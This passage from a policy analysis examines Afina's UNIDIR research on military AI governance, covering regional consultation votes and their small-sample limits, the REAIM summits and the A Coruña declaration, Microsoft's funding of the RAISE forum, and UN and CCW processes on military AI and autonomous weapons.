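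Each person had three votes, so a safeguard that everybody picked would get 33.3 per cent of all votes, and random choices would give each safeguard about 10 per cent. Multiplying a share by three gives the proportion of people who picked the safeguard. The two right-hand columns below are calculations from Afina's annex. The last column uses the smallest group sizes that fit the published percentages, assuming that everyone used all three votes.

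| System and safeguard | Region | Share of votes | Share of people | Smallest fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support, repeated legal reviews | All five | 16.1–18.5% | 48–56% | – |
| Electronic warfare, repeated legal reviews | Europe and North America | 23.3% | 70% | 7 of 10 |
| Electronic warfare, repeated legal reviews | West Asia and the Middle East | 3% | 9% | 1 of 11 |
| Electronic warfare, third-party review | Europe and North America | 13.3% | 40% | 4 of 10 |

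About half the participants in every region wanted repeated legal reviews for decision support. This is the most consistent of these results, and it fits Afina's argument that one review is not enough. However, the narrow range across regions is partly due to luck. The percentages for Latin America and the Caribbean imply only about 24 votes, from eight people, four of whom must have chosen repeated reviews. If one of those four had chosen differently, the option's share of the region's votes would have fallen from 16.7 to 12.5 per cent, well outside the range.

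The apparent sharp regional disagreement in the electronic-warfare figures may reflect just seven people in one room and one in another. If these two regions and this safeguard had been picked in advance, chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than once in a hundred tries. But five regions, ten safeguards and three systems allow 300 such comparisons, so a few wide gaps could appear even if the regions didn't differ.

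Afina's statement that no region gave third-party review a significant share for electronic warfare also doesn't fit the report's data. In Europe and North America, third-party review received 13.3 per cent, which tied it for second place with several other measures and means that roughly four in ten participants chose it. Afina may have had a stricter meaning of "significant" in mind, but on the ordinary meaning the statement is wrong for that region.

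The groups also differed greatly in size. The percentages imply about 135 votes from 45 people in Africa, compared with votes from only about eight people in Latin America and the Caribbean. Adding up all the votes would give the African group far more weight, while comparing percentages gives eight people the same weight as 45. Afina warns that the figures do not represent regional positions.

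## What do states agree on, and where does Afina think rules should be made?

The votes in the procurement exercise came from small, uneven groups, so they are weak evidence of what governments want. The discussions at the two rounds of regional consultations are better evidence.

The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first round to prepare for the Seoul summit of September 2024. Officials met in Singapore on 27 February, Istanbul on 23 May, Nairobi on 6 June and Santiago on 14 June, and European and North American states met online on 30 May.

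The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, which mediates in conflicts, ran a one-day forecasting exercise before each of the four in-person meetings. Participants worked through situations such as buying surveillance AI from abroad, making a military decision under time pressure in a tense standoff, and training police software on public databases and synthetic data. This gave officials new to the subject something concrete to discuss. It also meant the organisers had chosen the examples before any government gave its views.

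### Six points of agreement

Afina found that the regions converged on six points. States thought that military AI offers opportunities, that it must comply with international law and ethics, and that the human element keeps people accountable. They also wanted to work with companies and researchers, hold talks within their own regions, and build expertise. States can easily accept these points because none of them requires a specific commitment. Afina calls the convergence "nuanced" and notes that states had not agreed on what "responsible" means.

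States generally wanted human judgment, oversight and control, along with training for everyone from developers to commanders. But some argued that keeping a human in the loop may be neither feasible nor desirable in cyber defence, where an attack can spread before a person can respond.

Afina's legal view is more cautious than many governments' statements. *Benchmark I*, a 2026 paper by Afina and Mannsperger on a UNIDIR conference, records her remark there that IHL contains "no specific and precise obligation" for a human element. States and individuals are still responsible for what they do with AI. On this view, no rule requires a person at every step, so a lawyer should ask what kind of human involvement a particular attack needs to be lawful.

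States also agreed that working with industry is valuable, but they disagreed on how much to involve companies. Some thought governments alone should make the rules and companies should help carry them out. Others wanted industry and civil society to take part in the formal talks. Some Latin American and Asian states wanted companies to consider whether building systems for a war effort could count as direct participation in hostilities, which would make the developers lawful targets.

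### One problem, three legal approaches

Afina groups the differences under local circumstances, legal traditions, resources, how states rank risks and what outcome they want. In the clearest example, three regions worried about non-state armed groups using AI but approached the problem through different parts of the law.

African states emphasised human rights, especially under the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which includes a right to national and international peace and security. Human rights law applies in peacetime as well as in war, and generally protects individuals more than international humanitarian law does. Latin American and Caribbean states also looked to human rights law, mainly because their armed forces and police fight organised crime more often than they fight other armies. They focused on the right to life, which prohibits "arbitrary" killing.

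The states that met in Istanbul, from south-eastern Europe, the Middle East, the South Caucasus and Central Asia, were more concerned with accountability. They had no doubt that IHL applies to armed groups in a civil war, but saw difficulty in enforcing it when investigators can't reach the battlefield or the parties don't want to cooperate. They also wanted to consider compensation for civilian victims.

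Suppose a drone's software labels a man loading crates onto a boat as a member of an armed group. If he is a fighter in an armed conflict, soldiers may be allowed to attack him. If he is a smuggler in peacetime, the police may generally kill him only to protect life, so the same label would justify much less. If an armed group is flying the drone, a prosecutor needs to find out who launched it. A reliable log of what the drone detected and who approved each step would help answer the different legal questions in all three cases.

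### Do these differences lead to fragmentation?

The armed-groups case supports Afina's claim that regional differences need not split the governance of military AI. States can agree on logs, testing and investigations while giving different reasons for wanting them. African states wanted a similar arrangement for the rules themselves, with general principles at the international level, more specific ones for Africa, and the most detailed rules in national policy.

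States disagreed about binding rules. Some wanted a new treaty on military AI, some thought existing law was sufficient, and others wanted to deal first with lethal autonomous weapons. Governments had discussed those weapons for a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons. States in the region around Türkiye also saw a code of conduct as useful. The split was perhaps sharpest in Europe and North America, where some governments took the European Union's AI Act as a model for binding law, while others feared overregulation and opposed even documents that might lead to a treaty.

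Afina expects differences to be harmless most of the time if states coordinate and understand one another's reasons. But a government that opposes a treaty may understand why others support it and still block it. A voluntary code is also a difficult compromise if opponents see it as the first step towards a treaty. Afina concedes in the same report that differences in priorities can cause friction and "stand in the way of consensus".

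Failure to agree on a treaty would not alone fragment the law, because IHL would still bind everyone. The greater risk is a treaty that the main military powers refuse to join. This happened with anti-personnel landmines, which most countries have banned under a 1997 convention that China, Russia and the United States never joined. A similar split over AI could leave one member of a military coalition unable to use a target list produced by an ally's software. Afina's qualifications leave room for such cases, but they also make the claim hard to disprove. The claim is convincing when applied to differences of emphasis, but it remains unproven for binding rules.

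### What changed in 2025

Spain, which was to host the next summit, joined South Korea and the Netherlands in organising the second round. Between May and December 2025, officials met in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York, with UNIDIR as facilitator. UNIDIR followed each consultation with a one-day round table for companies, academics and civil society, except in Geneva, which had open sessions instead. The organisers also asked states what they thought of REAIM, and some states may have softened their criticism because the organisers were running it.

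Afina concludes that the question is now how to put principles for responsible military AI into practice, rather than which principles to choose. States asked for a collection of good practices, baseline expectations for suppliers, and a UN-led way to measure how ready each country is. Participants in the tabletop exercise worried that if an imported system failed, a poorer country might have no effective legal way to make a claim against the foreign company that built it.

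States agree less on principles than this conclusion suggests. Some, particularly in Latin America and the Caribbean, objected to counting greater lethality among the benefits of "responsible" AI. Others thought modern warfare gave them a responsibility to acquire military AI, as long as they used it in line with international law. Practical guidance on how to buy a more lethal drone can't satisfy a government that considers buying it irresponsible. Afina calls this a "fundamental dilemma" and leaves it to states to resolve.

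States also spoke more strongly about industry in 2025 than in 2024, when they had generally called its role important. Participants in every region now recognised that companies play a decisive part through their choices about design, data, testing and maintenance. Afina reports that people increasingly see structured engagement with industry as necessary for putting principles into practice, but many states questioned how effective this engagement would be and worried about their sovereignty.

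Attitudes to REAIM also changed. Many states preferred to hold talks between governments at the United Nations, where every member can take part and the rules of procedure are clear. Small delegations also can't attend every forum. Some participants saw REAIM as Western-led or didn't know how the hosts chose whom to invite. Others complained about visas and the reliance on English, and a few states said they had first seen the text of the 2024 outcome document at the summit.

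Many states that had not endorsed the Seoul text kept coming to the consultations, so not endorsing a document didn't necessarily mean rejecting REAIM. Some had no national AI policy to compare the text with, and some Latin American states objected to its reference to nuclear weapons. Participants valued REAIM as an informal place to meet companies and learn about the technology, and some thought it should concentrate on that and leave more room for the First Committee.

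### The A Coruña summit

The third summit took place in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, attracted less support than those of the first two summits.

| Summit | Outcome document | States endorsing it |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, later 45 |

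Neither China nor the United States endorsed the document, a first for a REAIM outcome, according to a commentary from RSIS (2026). Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported from the summit that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements. The complaints Afina recorded the year before may also have contributed.

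Dawn's version of the same report says that 35 of the 85 countries present signed up to 20 principles. These include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. States would also share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security", which leaves each free to decide how much to reveal.

Three weeks later RSIS counted 40 endorsements, and *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), an undated list from Spain's Foreign Ministry, names 45 states. The gradual rise fits what officials had told Afina about slow approval procedures at home. About 30 of the 45 states are European, and only France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom have nuclear weapons.

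The list includes all six states that organised or hosted the 2025 consultations. The only Latin American and Caribbean states on it are Chile, Ecuador and Panama. Costa Rica is missing, although it co-hosted the 2024 meeting in Santiago. REAIM (2026) opens by declaring that responsible military AI "can and should contribute to international peace and security", which may not have appealed to governments that wanted more emphasis on risk.

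RSIS was unsure whether there would be a fourth summit, and argued that any future one would have to do more than produce outcome documents. UNIDIR (2026) had already led discussions at A Coruña on how to apply the principles.

### RAISE and Microsoft's money

UNIDIR also runs a forum of its own, RAISE, which it launched with Microsoft's support. Its first meeting took place in Bellagio, Italy, in March 2024, and chose six priority themes:

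- knowledge and capacity-building
- trust-building
- the human element
- data practices
- life cycle management
- destabilisation

The themes soon reached governments. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2024) presented the forum's priorities shortly before the Seoul summit. UNIDIR then organised its first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics, held in Geneva on 27 and 28 March 2025, around the same six themes. Afina and Mannsperger wrote their paper as a baseline for the second conference, in June 2026.

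Much of that paper summarises what individual speakers said. A Singaporean defence official complained that training for governments often covers only AI's risks, which leaves states badly placed to make their own decisions. China's disarmament ambassador blamed export controls for a lack of trust. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said a more basic obstacle in unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts is that a single Chinese term covers both "AI safety" and "AI security".

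Joon Baek of Columbia University spoke about verification and came close to giving the best reply to Afina and Lewis's 2023 article on nuclear inspections. Baek thought chips were the easiest part of AI to monitor, partly because they have serial numbers, but that states would have to build trust before they could agree on such checks.

Microsoft's role may create a conflict of interest, because the company sells technology to armed forces and has a stake in any rules. Michael Karimian of Microsoft spoke at the 2025 conference and sat on the jury that assessed proposals for it. Afina also thanks Karimian among the supporters and reviewers of the 2026 consultation report, without naming an employer. Another AI company, Advai, helped fund the conference, and its chief executive spoke there.

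UNIDIR answers that the jury members acted in an independent capacity, and its consultation reports carry the usual disclaimer. This doesn't explain what UNIDIR would do if a sponsor's employee asked for a change to a report.

There is no sign that Microsoft dictated any conclusions. Afina's 2026 report includes demands that could be expensive for suppliers, such as liability after a sale, outside reviews and openness about training data. But closer engagement with industry, which the report presents as increasingly necessary, would also give companies more influence. That influence would matter more in UNIDIR's newer project with the UN human rights office, which is to write a framework of responsible behaviour for companies that make military AI. UNIDIR will consult both industry and governments. The framework would be easier to trust if UNIDIR published how much each company pays and kept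 sponsors' employees from reviewing drafts.

### The UN process

On 24 December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first specifically on AI in the military domain. Earlier UN talks on military AI had mostly concerned autonomous weapons. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to gather views from states, companies, scientists and civil society, mainly on other military uses of AI, and to write a report.

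UNIDIR helped governments prepare their submissions. *AI in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025) gave them background information, points to consider and suggested reading, much of it UNIDIR's own research. This was useful for ministries with few specialists, but it also means that a government whose submission resembles UNIDIR's work may not have reached its conclusions independently.

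Afina and Persi Paoli criticised how the UN collects views from organisations outside government. These organisations had to write in English, and many in poorer countries lacked the staff to contribute or never heard about the request. It was also unclear how much their contributions would influence the final report.

UNIDIR's own submission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications for International Peace* (2025), by Persi Paoli, Afina and four colleagues, warns that separate talks on subjects such as cyber operations and autonomous weapons could leave loopholes. It proposes a regular UN process covering military AI as a whole. States would begin by agreeing on core principles and might later turn them into voluntary norms or a code of conduct. They could also build confidence by giving notice of some exercises that involve AI and by reporting accidents and near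 misses.

The Secretary-General's report followed in June 2025. On 1 December the Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 on military AI in general and a separate resolution on nuclear command. Resolution 80/58 led to three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, which let states compare ideas without negotiating a text. Arguello's *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* builds on remarks at that meeting to suggest questions a government should ask before it signs a military AI contract.

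Talks on autonomous weapons started earlier and have gone further. In late 2016 the members of the CCW set up a group of government experts, which drafted 11 guiding principles that the members adopted in 2019. By May 2025, according to Afina and Persi Paoli, the group was working on a "rolling text" that records provisional agreement and includes a section on what characterises such weapons. Afina records that in 2024 some states wanted this work to lead to a new protocol to the CCW, while others objected that too few countries belong to the convention.

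The rolling text partly supports Afina's optimism, because states that disagree about a treaty have still worked on common wording. But provisional wording doesn't settle whether any rules will be binding, and the group works by consensus, so a few governments can hold up an agreement. Rules on autonomous weapons may also do little about decision-support systems that recommend targets to a human commander.

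### What Afina recommends and what states must decide

Afina wants different rules made at different levels. The fullest version of this view is in the UNIDIR submission, which Afina wrote with five co-authors. The United Nations would provide common principles, regional organisations would adapt them to local threats, and governments would write the detailed policies and procedures. In the 2024 report, Afina describes these efforts as complementary and notes that states want a clearer division of work between forums.

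Afina's 2024 report also recommends standardised training, perhaps with certificates, and a way for engineers and policymakers to work together, possibly modelled on computer emergency response teams. It favours transparency standards for cross-border military or police operations. Small Caribbean states, for example, sometimes let a larger country help them fight crime, but may not learn how it uses AI on their territory or be able to hold it accountable.

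Afina doesn't say in these works whether there should be a general treaty on military AI. Persi Paoli and colleagues would start with principles and possibly voluntary norms, while leaving states free to negotiate binding rules for particular uses, such as autonomous weapons. This could suit governments that oppose a treaty, because they could spend years discussing voluntary measures instead. But a treaty would not bind governments that didn't join it, so supporters of binding rules may gain more from an early agreement on principles than from waiting for a treaty that the main military powers would reject.

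States would still have to decide which uses to prohibit, how much human involvement to require, and what kind of UN body should do the work. Afina and Persi Paoli also end their 2025 paper by asking what governance is needed at each level, and leave the answer to their readers.
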